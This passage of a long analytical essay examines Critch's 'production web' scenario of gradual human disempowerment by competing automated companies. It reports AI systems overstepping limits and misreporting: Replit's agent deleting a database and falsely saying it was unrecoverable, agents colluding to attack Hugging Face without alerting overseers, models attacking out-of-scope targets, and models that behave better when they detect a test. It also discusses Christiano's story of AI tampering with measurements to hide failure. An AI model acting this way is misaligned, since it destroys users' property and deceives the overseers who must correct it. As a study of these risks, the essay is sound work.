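The developers of the most capable AI systems also compete intensely, and several have said they would like to go more slowly. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in a new version of its safety policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what the premise predicts, because the company was unwilling to pause at the cost of its position.

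Yet both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work later that year. In July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused part of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold for longer, until August 28. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced that the company had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training. The company then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported that month. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved a release planned for October.

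So a leading company can pause part of its work on its own, at least after an accident and for a few weeks. A company that stood still for two weeks every year would grow at about 96% of its rivals' rate, which is almost exactly Christiano's case. It would keep most of its position for a very long time. But the pauses covered only training, testing and some uses of the newest models, and none was a lasting decision to work more slowly. They were also responses to specific incidents, and nothing so visible goes wrong in the production web's early years.

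In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed on its own only to the evaluators, the step that slows development the least. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment, the news agency ANI reported. Both companies publish figures on how much of their research AI does, but Bodkin and colleagues note that neither has proposed a level at which those figures would trigger a limit.

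### Rules for every company, and buyers who pay for people

A rule that binds every company removes the competitive disadvantage of human oversight. In the earlier example, if reviews add 3 to every company's costs, the price rises by about 3, so customers pay for the oversight and no company loses ground to the others.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) shows, for a related problem, why competing companies automate more than is best for them as a group. Each task that a company automates saves it an amount s in wages but destroys an amount ℓ of demand for the products of all N companies in the market, of which the company loses only ℓ/N. Automating gets harder as a company does more of it, at a rate k. Each company therefore automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks, whereas the best share for all of them together is (s − ℓ)/k. The excess grows with the number of competitors. If s is 0.6, ℓ is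 0.5 and k is 1, a monopolist automates 10% of tasks, each of two competitors automates 35%, and each of ten automates 55%.

Dropping human review has the same structure as the layoff model if the company that does it keeps the gain in speed and spreads the risk over everyone. But in the layoff model the companies lose sales, so they would all benefit from a common limit and have a reason to ask for one. In the production web, much of the harm comes later and falls on people outside the companies. Directors who dislike what competition forces them to do still have a reason to support a common rule, and a government can impose one without the antitrust problem that Critch mentioned. Foreign competitors would escape the rule unless it also covered what they sell in the country.

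What the rule requires matters as much as whom it covers. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and cannot do, but Bodkin and colleagues observe that it is vague about how much understanding is enough. The first duties for such systems do not begin until December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). If a rule required only a person's approval, companies could easily satisfy it with the silent approvals that He and colleagues counted.

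Bodkin and colleagues propose a test that is harder to fake, in which an independent auditor would pick a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they could not, the work would stop until they could, and a team that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release products. The cost would be modest because the auditors would examine only a sample. The proposal is for AI developers, and nobody has tried it, but the same test would work for an automated company's purchasing or lending. Companies would probably resist it because it would limit how far they could expand beyond what their people understand.

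Buyers could also keep human-overseen companies in business by paying more for their products. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) models a company's choice between keeping a human team and automating most of it. A company that keeps its team may earn a premium because its employees can adapt the product, check it, or answer for it. The advantage of keeping a team also grows as more companies keep theirs, because their employees' wages enlarge the market. If automation cuts each company's team from 100 people to 20, a market where every company keeps its team employs five times as many people as one where every company automates. Either outcome can then sustain itself, and a small push at the right time could determine which one takes hold.

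The premium in this model is an assumption, and the protection it gives would depend on its size in real markets. It is most plausible where the buyer is a person who cares who makes the decisions, as in medicine or teaching. But a production web consists largely of companies that sell to other companies, and an automated steel buyer will pay for human review only if it makes the steel better. Buyers' preferences would therefore probably protect clinics and schools for much longer than mines and steel mills.

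## Whether obedient AI would warn its owners in time

Competition may push people out of a company's decisions, but they can still ask the AI that replaced them what is going on. The production web stories reach their ending only if the AI gives no warning, warns too late, or warns people who then do nothing. Commenters on *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* immediately challenged the second premise, that the companies' own AI neither warns people nor restrains the companies.

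### What an aligned chief executive would do

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, wrote that the management assistants in the stories are not aligned with the goals of their users and owners. On this reading, the catastrophe comes from the familiar problem of AI that does not do what its owner wants, and the large number of companies adds little. Kosoy accepted that a world of many AI systems could bring problems of its own. Systems that each serve their owner faithfully might still settle on one outcome when every owner would prefer another. Aligned systems might also have to compete with unaligned ones already in use, so alignment would have to come without a loss of capability. But she found neither problem in the stories as Critch told them.

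Christiano asked which decisions would lead to the disaster in these stories. An aligned company would also automate fully, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as it could, so none of that explains why its owners lose out. He asked when such a company starts to use its resources against its shareholders' interests, and how it becomes unable to pay them. He also asked why an aligned chief executive wouldn't explain the situation to the worried board, since it would need the directors' cooperation to avoid the disaster. At the end of the stories, the machines still build factories and supply themselves with electricity while the water and oxygen run out. Christiano thought aligned machines would put as much effort into maintaining the water and oxygen.

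Carl Shulman, who researches the long-term risks of AI, extended the argument from boards to governments. He considered AI advisers that were more capable than any human and would at least not blatantly lie to their users about a coming extermination. He argued that such advisers would warn the leaders of the major powers that conflict, or unregulated havens for AI, could kill those leaders along with everyone else. They would also help officials detect and suppress any attempt by an AI company to overthrow the government. Shulman expected that a few great powers could agree on a response, and he thought this modest kind of alignment would remove most of the risk. In his view, the United States and China might still wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, but they probably would not.

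The objection is stronger against restraint than against warnings, because restraint loses a company business, as the first premise holds, while a warning has almost no effect on it. A company may lose customers if a director has to approve every sale, but not if its AI sends the directors a frank yearly account of where the industry is heading. Critch replied that boards would no longer meet their automated chief executives often enough to have such conversations. Infrequent meetings would explain why boards miss many small changes, but a single conversation would be enough to raise the possibility of extinction.

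### Alignment by degrees

Critch thought his critics treated alignment as a yes-or-no property, while he saw it as a matter of degree. He would have called the systems in his stories "imperfectly aligned", but he was willing to use the critics' word, "misaligned". He considered it dangerous to treat numbers close to 1 as if they were 1. Multiplying 1 by itself a million times gives 1, but doing the same with 0.9999 gives about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

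If each decision preserves 99.99% of what a board wants and the losses multiply, half is lost after about 6,900 decisions, or about a week's work for a company that makes 1,000 purchases a day. But the losses keep multiplying only if nobody corrects them. If the board corrected the accumulated losses after every 1,000 decisions, the share preserved would never fall below about 90%. A system that looked for its own errors and fixed them would need even less help from the board. Critch acknowledged that nearly aligned systems might become fully aligned this way, but he doubted that many would be close enough, and he thought that it would also depend on how other parties bargained.

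Christiano disagreed that the systems were nearly aligned. He considered it a standard case of misalignment if a system kept a board satisfied with each decision while drifting further and further from what the board really wanted. His other examples were a system that takes its owner's property and does not return it on request, and a system that behaves well only when someone can check.

Critch also expected companies to accept AI that was reliable enough to protect or improve their own competitive position, even if it was not reliable enough for a world economy that keeps humans alive. Each part of the production web would then satisfy the people who deal with it well enough to stay in operation, while the web as a whole was leading to disaster. Christiano found this hard to reconcile with the ending, in which the owners no longer receive profits, because AI that leaves its owner with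 nothing fails even the owner's selfish standard. The two positions are compatible only if the owners' losses begin after they have lost the power to switch the AI off.

Another reader showed how owners could lose even if an AI follows its instructions exactly. Companies commonly try to raise their share price, which is not the same as benefiting their shareholders. A company may raise its share price by poisoning the town where a shareholder lives, or by ruining a competitor whose shares she also owns. An AI told only to raise the share price could do either without warning her, whereas an intent-aligned AI would ask her first.

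### Honest with the wrong person

An AI adviser that is useful to a chief executive and honest with them could still leave the company's directors worse informed than before. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) models a company whose chief executive has a private AI adviser. Because the AI partly replaces the directors' advice, the chief executive has less reason to share information with them. Companies respond by making their boards less independent, which restores the sharing, but these boards monitor less and replace the chief executive less often. The harm is smaller if the board also uses AI. The chief executive in the model is human, and the model does not deal with catastrophe.

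Critch told a similar story about two cultures, A and B, that both have advanced AI and want to preserve human values. Within A, a group emerges that cares more about business efficiency, but the change is too subtle to prompt the leaders of A and B to meet and regulate it. The group's fully automated companies make A so productive that it threatens B. By then A's leaders can no longer control the group, and B lets a similar group grow to keep up. The AI does what the members of these groups want, but those members do not put human survival first, and in the end they lose control too.

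This story answers Kosoy's objection, because the AI is aligned with its users. But it requires people to carry on after hearing that their businesses were going to kill them. Some might doubt the warning or think the danger was far off, but it is hard to believe that they would all keep going once the danger was close and their own advisers confirmed it.

### Why the AI systems would not make a deal

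In Critch's account, every board wishes the others would slow down. He later said he should have called this a "bargaining failure" at more points in the story. One participant asked why the automated chief executives would not solve the problem themselves, since one or more of them could independently warn their boards of the danger, propose a joint slowdown and negotiate with the other companies. Kosoy had similarly argued that if people know how to align one AI with one owner, they can ask that AI to design systems that cooperate.

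The automated companies in the stories are very good at making deals, which makes it harder to tell whether obedient AI would warn its owners in time. Critch thought they would bargain well because simple goals, such as producing more, are easier to negotiate over than complicated ones, such as safeguarding human values. The parts of each culture that pursue production would cooperate with one another and overwhelm the cultures they came from. Christiano asked for an example. If American and Chinese widget makers shared what they knew, both industries might grow faster, but an American company that gave its knowledge away would do worse than one that sold it, so competition would select against the cooperation that Critch's argument needs.

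Another participant in the discussion gave an example that supports Critch. Two AI systems each give a weight of 0.9 to human values and 0.1 to controlling resources. Training has taught them to reach a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither can do better by changing only its own behavior. If the only such outcome is ruthless competition that makes the Earth uninhabitable, the two mostly aligned systems will cause a disaster together.

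A small flaw in each AI system is much more dangerous in an economy with thousands of automated companies than in one with only a few. Suppose that a system gives a weight of 0.1 to its own resources and 0.9 to the harm it causes humanity. It would gain G in resources by joining the competition, and N systems share equally in causing a total harm H. Joining is worthwhile for the system if 0.1 × G is greater than 0.9 × H/N, so G has to exceed 9H/N. With two systems, the gain has to be more than 4.5 times the total harm, which is implausible if the harm is extinction. With 1,000 systems, a gain of just under 1% of the total harm is enough.

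The participant who proposed the example also gave two reasons to doubt it. First, an AI system that plans by predicting what people would approve of would not choose the ruinous equilibrium, because people would not approve of it. Second, systems that bargain badly would probably also be bad at acquiring resources, so a web of successful companies should contain skilled negotiators able to sign a contract that limits them all.

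A contract would still need a way to check that every company kept to it, and some companies might not sign. Critch thought these were problems for research, and he cited blockchain contracts, which carry out their terms automatically, as an early example of technology that changes how people cooperate. Competition law could also get in the way, as he had said of the boards. But an AI that told its board about these obstacles would already have given the warning, and the directors could take the matter to their government.

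### When the instruments are wrong

A week after Critch's post, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), which explains the AI systems' silence better than the production web stories do. In it, people handle AI more competently than he expected, but alignment is somewhat harder and the result is worse. The failure arises because people train the systems to produce results that look good by whatever measurements people can make. The systems do not secretly acquire goals of their own in training, which is the problem researchers call inner alignment.

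As AI takes over more of industry, finance and auditing, people can no longer follow the details and depend on sensors, records and reports. Sometimes they discover that results looked good in the reports but were actually bad. They respond sensibly, with better instruments, stricter rules and other AI systems to do the checking. Each fix works for a while, and the systems learn to do well on the improved measurements. Eventually the most effective way to produce good readings is to control the instruments and keep people from finding out.

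An AI system like this would not warn its owners, because admitting that things were going badly would itself count as a bad result. Its owners might ask every day and be reassured each time. Asking the other AI systems that check its work might not help either, since they had the same kind of training.

One reader thought the dispute between Critch and Christiano came down to whether "constant vigilance" can work with AI systems that honestly pursue some measure of profit or approval instead of exactly what people want. In this reader's view, Critch believes that lower competitive pressure, good institutions and close oversight could sometimes keep such systems in check indefinitely, while Christiano believes it is almost always easier to fix the misalignment itself. The reader took Christiano's second story as a counterexample to vigilance, because people in it keep watch and succeed for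 some time before they fail.

### What each side has to assume

Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter about alignment research, thought that Critch's story relied on both a failure of alignment and a failure of coordination, and that fixing either would leave it not very plausible. Critch agreed, so the dispute was largely about which failure people were more likely to fix without extra help. Critch thought that large technology companies already had strong reasons to make their systems do what they wanted, and that far fewer people were working on bargaining. Christiano answered that in the stories, the companies try to make their systems do what they want and fail.

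A halt fails in the way Kosoy and Christiano describe only if AI misleads its owners almost everywhere. If the AI in each of 100 large companies had only a 5% chance of clearly warning its board, independently of the others, there would be a 99.4% chance that at least one board got a warning. Universal silence therefore needs a common cause, and the obvious candidate is that the companies might all run on a few models that went through similar training. A lone warning could also get lost among false alarms, or people could dismiss it as a malfunction if every other system disagreed.

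Critch's version allows for honest AI. Directors and governments receive the warnings but still fail to agree on a halt, even with AI to help them negotiate. That is easy to believe while the warnings concern a distant and uncertain danger, but much harder once the systems agree that extinction is near, unless the companies are by then too strong or too necessary to stop. His account therefore works only if it becomes too late to stop the companies while the warnings are still vague.

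In 2021 Critch put the chance of such a race to the bottom this century at 10% or more. In this scenario, two or more cultures gradually give up control over their technology until humanity dies out. He put the chance of a single system or group taking over the world at about 3% at most. Both estimates were well below those he had held three years earlier, because researchers had begun to discuss the dangers more openly and governments were pressing to regulate technology companies. By 2024 he was far more pessimistic, giving 50% and 35% for broadly similar outcomes.

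An honest AI could also fail to see the disaster coming. One participant imagined two countries whose military AIs sincerely recommend threats that lead to a war nobody wanted. Shulman doubted that leaders would hand irreversible control to systems that were so bad at forecasting. The participant replied that leaders, especially if they were in a hurry, might assume AI that outperformed them in many fields would do so in this one too. The same could happen in an economy. An AI that is very good at running a steel company may know no more than its directors about what thousands of such companies will do to the water supply.

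### How AI agents have behaved since 2025

Today's AI agents provide some evidence about whether AI follows instructions and reports honestly. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's AI agent had deleted his live database after he told it to change nothing. The agent also told him that he could not restore the data, which was false. It may not have meant to deceive him, but an owner who believed it would still have been misled.

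Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, measured how often OpenAI's models deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to a task. Anti-scheming training reduced the rate in o3 from 13% to 0.4%, which supports the view that developers can make AI more honest when they try. But the models sometimes recognized that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this made them behave better, so the improvement outside the tests may be smaller.

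The UK government's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, in a simulation and with some of OpenAI's safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs without being asked to, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the comparison doesn't support the hope that more capable models will automatically respect limits better.

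Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that some of Anthropic's models had broken into real organizations during tests that the company had set up wrongly. The incidents went back to April, and the company disclosed them at the end of July.

The July attack on Hugging Face is the closest thing to a test of whether one AI system among many will raise the alarm. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The other 500 or so did not alert OpenAI in time to stop it. OpenAI did not conclude that its agents were probably responsible until July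 20, four days after Hugging Face made the attack public.

METR thought that the agents' main motive was apparently to understand how the test would score them. This resembles Christiano's second story, in which systems that people train to get good results turn their attention to the measurements. The resemblance is limited, because METR did not think that stealing the answers was the agents' main aim. The agents were also in a hacking test, which measures skill at breaking into computers. An AI that manages purchasing for a steel mill has much less reason to break into anything.

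OpenAI shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), relayed a Wall Street Journal report that in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the scope people had authorized. This counts against Critch's expectation that developers will get alignment more or less right for commercial reasons, since one of the richest developers had not done so by September 2026. It also counts against the idea that companies will tolerate any fault that does not hurt their profits, because OpenAI gave up a release while competing hard with other developers.

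The shelved release also shows that people can learn about a fault without the AI reporting it. OpenAI had staff who could design the tests and judge the results, and it still controlled whether to release the model. A board could order similar tests of its automated chief executive, but only while it still had people, or software independent of that chief executive, able to tell a good result from one that merely looked good.

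## How growth and cheap goods can hide the loss of control

People can discover a fault that an AI system never reports, as OpenAI did with the model it shelved, but only if they look in the right place. Governments and voters mostly judge an economy's health by growth and prices. According to the third premise, both will look excellent while the production web forms, so anyone who proposes a halt will seem to be arguing against an economy that is doing well.

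### What output figures count

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the usual measure of an economy's output. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross domestic product (GDP)* counts only final goods and services, leaving out whatever producers use up in making something else. The total is household consumption plus investment, government spending, and exports, minus imports. In an example from a Macmillan economics textbook, a mine sells ore for $4,200, a steelmaker sells steel for $9,000, and a carmaker sells a car for $21,500. Sales add up to $34,700, but GDP is $21,500, because the price of the car already includes the steel and the ore.

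Alexander's two companies trade steel for mining robots. Suppose the robot company buys steel for 60 a year and sells robots for 100 to the steel company, which uses them to dig its own ore. GDP does not count the steel separately, because it ends up inside the robots, but it counts the robots as investment, because they are equipment that lasts. GDP is therefore 100 higher, although no person has received anything. If the new robots only replace worn-out ones, the companies have gained nothing either, and a net measure of output, which subtracts the wear on equipment, would put their contribution at zero. But if they built more robots each year than they wore out, the net measure would rise as well.

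GDP does not distinguish investment that will one day serve people from investment that only leads to more investment. This hardly matters in an ordinary economy, because investment there eventually produces something that people buy.

AI already affects the growth figures. The first official estimate for the third quarter of 2026 put US growth at an annual rate of 3.4%. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reported that investment in computers and related equipment grew at 37.4%, while investment in housing fell by 3.3% as data centers squeezed out home building. President Trump said of the figures, "The country is doing unbelievably well." A month later the government raised its estimate to 4.3%, the fastest growth in three years, according to The Standard's *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher* (2026). The United States is not a production web,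 and consumer spending grew at 4.2%, almost as fast as the whole economy. But a president who looked only at the headline figure could have said the same thing even if the computers had served nobody.

### Richer and less powerful

Kulveit and colleagues describe relative disempowerment, in which people keep substantial wealth and purchasing power but steadily lose their share of economic influence. They distinguish it from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy.

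Suppose output is 100 and households consume 70 of it. Thirty years later, output is 1,000 and households consume 100. If prices and population have not changed, living standards have risen 43%, but the share of output produced for households has fallen from 70% to 10%. With steady growth, output rises by about 8% a year and consumption by about 1.2%.

| Year | Output | Household consumption | Households' share |
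|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| 5 | 147 | 74 | 51% |
| 10 | 215 | 79 | 37% |
| 20 | 464 | 89 | 19% |
| 30 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

No household in this example ever has a bad year, so none has a reason of its own to complain. Prosperity hides the shift from people who watch only their own income or total growth, but anyone who divides consumption by output can see it within five years.

The share of output that households consume is only a rough guide to their influence. A country that saves heavily to build railways and power stations will have a low share for a while, though its citizens may be firmly in control. Households could also consume 70% of output while AI chose most of what they bought. It matters too whether people could still turn the other 900 units to their own uses if they wanted to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise argues that people might stay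 numerous and prosperous while losing influence over the direction of civilization, but that the loss is permanent only if they also have no realistic way to regain it. Relative disempowerment therefore leaves a halt possible at first.

Kulveit and colleagues expect absolute disempowerment to arrive partly through prices. AI systems may outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, while things that mostly take thought to produce, such as entertainment in virtual worlds, become abundant. Averaged together, these prices can look reassuring. Suppose a household spends 40 on food, power and rent and 60 on everything else. If the necessities double in price to 80 and everything else falls by 90% to 6, the same purchases cost 86, and the official cost of living has fallen by 14%. But a poorer household with an income of 60, which used to have 20 left after buying its necessities, can no longer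 afford them. The fall in US home building is a mild case of machines and people competing for the same resources, though a single quarter is weak evidence.

### What low prices do to antitrust law

Antitrust law lets governments act against companies that suppress competition. The consumer welfare standard counts higher prices, lower output and worse quality as harm to buyers. A competitor's bankruptcy does not count as harm if buyers end up better off. This rules out most complaints about the companies in the stories, because buyers pay less and get more even as human-overseen companies close and workers leave.

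Very low prices can be illegal if a company sells below cost to ruin its rivals and then raises prices to recover its losses. The US Supreme Court has required evidence of both steps since 1993. The companies in the stories sell cheaply because their costs are low, and they never raise their prices, so they would pass this test.

US courts have mostly judged antitrust cases by consumer welfare since 1979, when the Supreme Court called the main antitrust statute a "consumer welfare prescription", though officials have stretched that standard. In 2023 the two federal antitrust agencies published merger guidelines that also protect competition for workers and suppliers, and the Federal Trade Commission's new chairman kept them in force in February 2025. In 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, which is free to users, partly because Google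 could charge advertisers more. So *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* goes a little too far in calling a case against cheap and plentiful goods difficult or impossible, since officials could look for harm to workers or business customers.

A broader antitrust standard would still do little to stop a production web. Antitrust officials break up companies and block mergers so that more companies compete, and in these stories competition pushes people out of the decisions. A government that wanted to halt automated companies would do better to pass a law requiring human review across a sector, which would not depend on proof that prices have risen. The failure of antitrust law therefore does not explain why legislators never pass other laws to stop these companies.

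### Records that regulators cannot check

In the stories, regulators lose track of the companies because of a switch to digital currencies, records that no person can follow, or unhelpful reports. The switch of currency is the least convincing of these explanations. The companies still sell to people who pay in dollars, and governments can insist on taxes in dollars, so officials would see money entering and leaving the web of companies even if they could not follow it inside. But the switch could badly distort output statistics, which statisticians calculate from companies' records. In year 30 of the example, if they had no record of the 900 units that households did not consume, they would measure output as 100 and conclude that households consumed all of it rather than a tenth, so they would miss the sign that people had lost influence.

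Unreadable records are a more serious obstacle, though auditors have never relied on reading everything. They usually pick a sample of entries and compare them with something outside the company's books, such as a bank statement or the steel in a warehouse. Officials could likewise measure how much electricity, ore and water a plant takes in and what leaves its gates. These measurements would show what the company did but not why, and in version 1c the regulators want to know how the companies' objectives will benefit society. Physical evidence can't answer that question, and software that runs a company can easily write a persuasive answer.

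Regulators can at least find out whether they are being fooled. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests sending the people who oversee AI examples they ought to flag, to see whether they are approving everything. It also counts people as more disempowered when they are less able to predict how a system will behave. An agency could apply both ideas to company reports by slipping in some false ones and asking its auditors to predict from the genuine ones what a company will buy next quarter. If the auditors failed both tests, the agency would know its reports were worthless. One commenter replied that tests with planted examples mostly catch errors that are easy to define, and miss other reasons why oversight fails, such as officials who fear liability or respond slowly to problems they have correctly identified.

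### Which figures would reveal the change

Kulveit and colleagues use two figures to show that today's economy consists mainly of people producing for people. Household consumption makes up about 70% of US GDP, and workers' pay has stayed at about 60% of GDP for over a century. The Standard reported in November 2026 that household consumption was still more than two-thirds of the economy.

The share going to workers looks much worse on another official measure, which covers businesses outside farming. It was at its lowest level, 52.8%, in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). The series began in 1947 and peaked at 66.2% in 1960 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*).

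AI probably explains little of the fall in the US labor share. In Texas Border Business' *Nonfarm Business Sector Records Lowest Labor Share in Economic History* (2026), the economist Ray Perryman wrote that the share was still over 64% in 2001 and dropped substantially after the recessions of 2001 and 2007–2009, long before companies had AI that could do office work. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) attributes the decline to weaker unions and the move of factory jobs overseas. In Roytburg's *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (2026), Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, says that recent productivity gains predate AI. Perryman does link the decline to technology in general, and he expects AI to push the share down further.

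Not all the money that workers no longer receive goes to owners. Perryman cites an estimate that nearly 17 cents of each dollar of gross income covers wear on equipment, and says that about 10 cents goes to taxes. After allowing for both, he puts the share going to profits, interest and rents at 22.6%, up from about 17% in 2000.

The labor share would therefore be a poor warning sign that people were losing control. It had been falling for two decades before companies could automate much office work, so nobody could tell how much of a further fall came from that loss. Households also remained the main buyers even though the labor share fell by more than 11 points after 2001, because people also live on pensions, dividends, benefits and savings.

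The share of trade between automated companies and the share of investment that companies decide on without people would measure the loss of control in these stories more directly, but official statistics include neither. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2019) does trace sales between industries in its input-output accounts, including trade that cancels out of GDP. But those accounts group producers by what they make, so a steel mill run by software would be counted with one run by people.

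Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP separately from labor and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much AI spends without supervision. Governments could ask companies for the last two. They would need to interpret the answers carefully, because heavy use of AI does not always mean less human power. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that people who have AI write all their code are not necessarily disempowered.

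### Proposed indexes

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, written for the research institute RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) note that this loss has no widely accepted measure. They propose counting "decisive coalitions", groups whose agreement is enough to settle a decision, and tracking how large the smallest ones are and who belongs to them. On a board of five directors with majority voting, for example, any three can decide. If the company gives its AI two votes, a majority becomes four of seven. Two directors can then win with the AI's support, but four must agree to win without it.

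An AI can also gain power by choosing which proposals the board sees. Counting votes would miss this change if the AI had no vote, because the board would still have five members and any three could decide. Moon and Boudreaux treat this control of the agenda as a separate way for people to lose influence. They also recommend testing whether an organization could still return decisions to people, which comes closest to measuring whether a halt is possible.

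*GAGI* (2026) proposes an index of living standards that accounts for inequality. It multiplies GDP per person by one minus the Gini coefficient, an inequality measure that runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything), and divides the result by consumer prices. The index would fail in the thirty-year example because, if inequality and prices stayed the same, it would rise tenfold with GDP even though households were consuming only 43% more.

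*The Human Utility Factor* (Kandasamy, 2026), a proposal by an independent researcher, reports that this index has lagged behind GDP per person in all seven G7 economies since 2010, and by more since 2022. Some of the gap arises because the formula corrects for inflation twice, dividing GDP that is already inflation-adjusted by consumer prices. At 2% annual inflation, the index would fall 27% behind GDP per person in 16 years even if inequality never changed. The gap is therefore weak evidence that AI has harmed anyone.

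Other projects measure something else or are at an early stage. *The AI Power Disparity Index* proposes a way to track how power shifts among the groups that build, use and are affected by AI. *Tracking AI Influence* is a website that collects indicators of gradual disempowerment in the economy, culture and society.

### Worry in good times

One objection to the premise is that people do worry about AI while the economy is growing. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that half of US adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, and only one in ten was more excited than concerned. The Politico poll in which half of US adults wanted AI development paused appeared in a discussion from September 2026, during the quarter with the fastest growth in three years.

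However, the growth figure overstates how good the times were. Hourly pay rose 3.7% in a year but did not keep up with inflation, according to Perryman, and The Standard reported that richer households were doing most of the spending while households in general saved less. CBS News' *This number helps explain why many Americans are down on the economy* (2026) linked the public's gloom to workers' low share of income. In the stories, the gains are shared more widely. The American case therefore shows that people can worry while output is booming, but not that they would worry as much if they were all getting richer.

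Many people can worry about AI every year for thirty years without any one year seeming like the time to call a halt. Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that visible crises also draw money and staff away from slower ones, until governments no longer have anyone able to deal with the slow problems. His remedy includes protected budgets for institutions that work on prevention. He supports the argument with simulations, so its plausibility depends on the assumptions he chose, but competition for officials' attention is a familiar problem.

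A threshold agreed in advance would deal with part of this problem. Kandasamy compared 32 sets of rules and guidelines for AI and found none with an enforceable limit on harm to the economy as a whole. Suppose a law required an inquiry into automated companies whenever households' share of output fell below 50%. In the thirty-year example, the inquiry would begin in the sixth year, when society could probably still bear a halt. The law would need honest statistics, a way to tell a production web from a boom in railway building, and officials willing to investigate companies when output had grown by almost half and households were 6% better off.

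## Responsibility spread across many people and systems

An inquiry into automated companies needs someone to answer its questions, but according to the fourth premise of the production web stories, no one has to, because each company, owner, developer and official contributes only a little to the outcome.

### Many hands and responsibility gaps

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about public officials. Many officials contribute to a government's decisions in different ways, so it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson still thought officials could be personally responsible for their own part. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum extended the problem to computing. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the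 1980s because of faults in its software, design and testing. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel and his colleagues later defined the problem more narrowly, as cases where a group is responsible for an outcome but no single member is.

Suppose 1,000 automated companies each pump one unit of water a year from a basin that can spare 800, and the basin dries up. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. Here the answer is yes for every company, because the other 999 would have emptied the basin anyway.

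The philosopher Andreas Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for a problem with machines that learn. If a machine acts in a way that its maker could not foresee and its operator could not control, it seems unfair to blame either of them, and the machine cannot take the blame itself. Unlike the problem of many hands, which can arise among people who have no machines, a responsibility gap can arise with one machine and one owner.

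Limited liability is a more ordinary obstacle. It normally caps shareholders' losses at what they invested. If a company with assets of 10 million causes 50 million of damage, its victims may be left 40 million short even though everybody knows which company was responsible.

The first category in Critch and Russell's taxonomy, "diffusion of responsibility", also covers harms that involve no production web. In one of their stories, employers use a free algorithm to screen out applicants who are likely to be arrested within a year. Innocent people who resemble past convicts cannot find work, and more of them steal. The police use the same algorithm, so they arrest more of the unemployed, which makes the predictions worse. Each employer has only made a cautious hiring decision, and regulators struggle to build a case against the use of public information.

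### Blame and the authority to stop

The production web stories treat who is to blame for the harm and who has the authority to stop it as one question. The flash crash of May 6, 2010, which Critch and Russell use as a real example of diffused responsibility, shows that the answers can be very different.

US market regulators reported later that year that one fund's very large automated sale of futures contracts had helped set off the crash, as other firms' algorithms reacted to it. The futures exchange's automatic mechanism paused trading for five seconds, and prices then began to recover. Exchanges later canceled the most extreme trades, and the month after the crash regulators began introducing similar pauses for individual shares. Prosecutors did not charge anyone until 2015, when they accused a trader in London of contributing to the crash. The futures exchange could pause trading without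 first finding out who was responsible, because it had authority over everyone who traded on it.

A legislature has similar authority over the companies in its territory. Critch and Russell give the example of lead in food, which can damage people's mental health even when the amount in any one meal is too small to notice. Governments control it by testing products and requiring legible records, and they do not first have to prove which meal harmed whom. In the basin example, a law could limit each company to 0.8 units of water without deciding who had dried up the basin.

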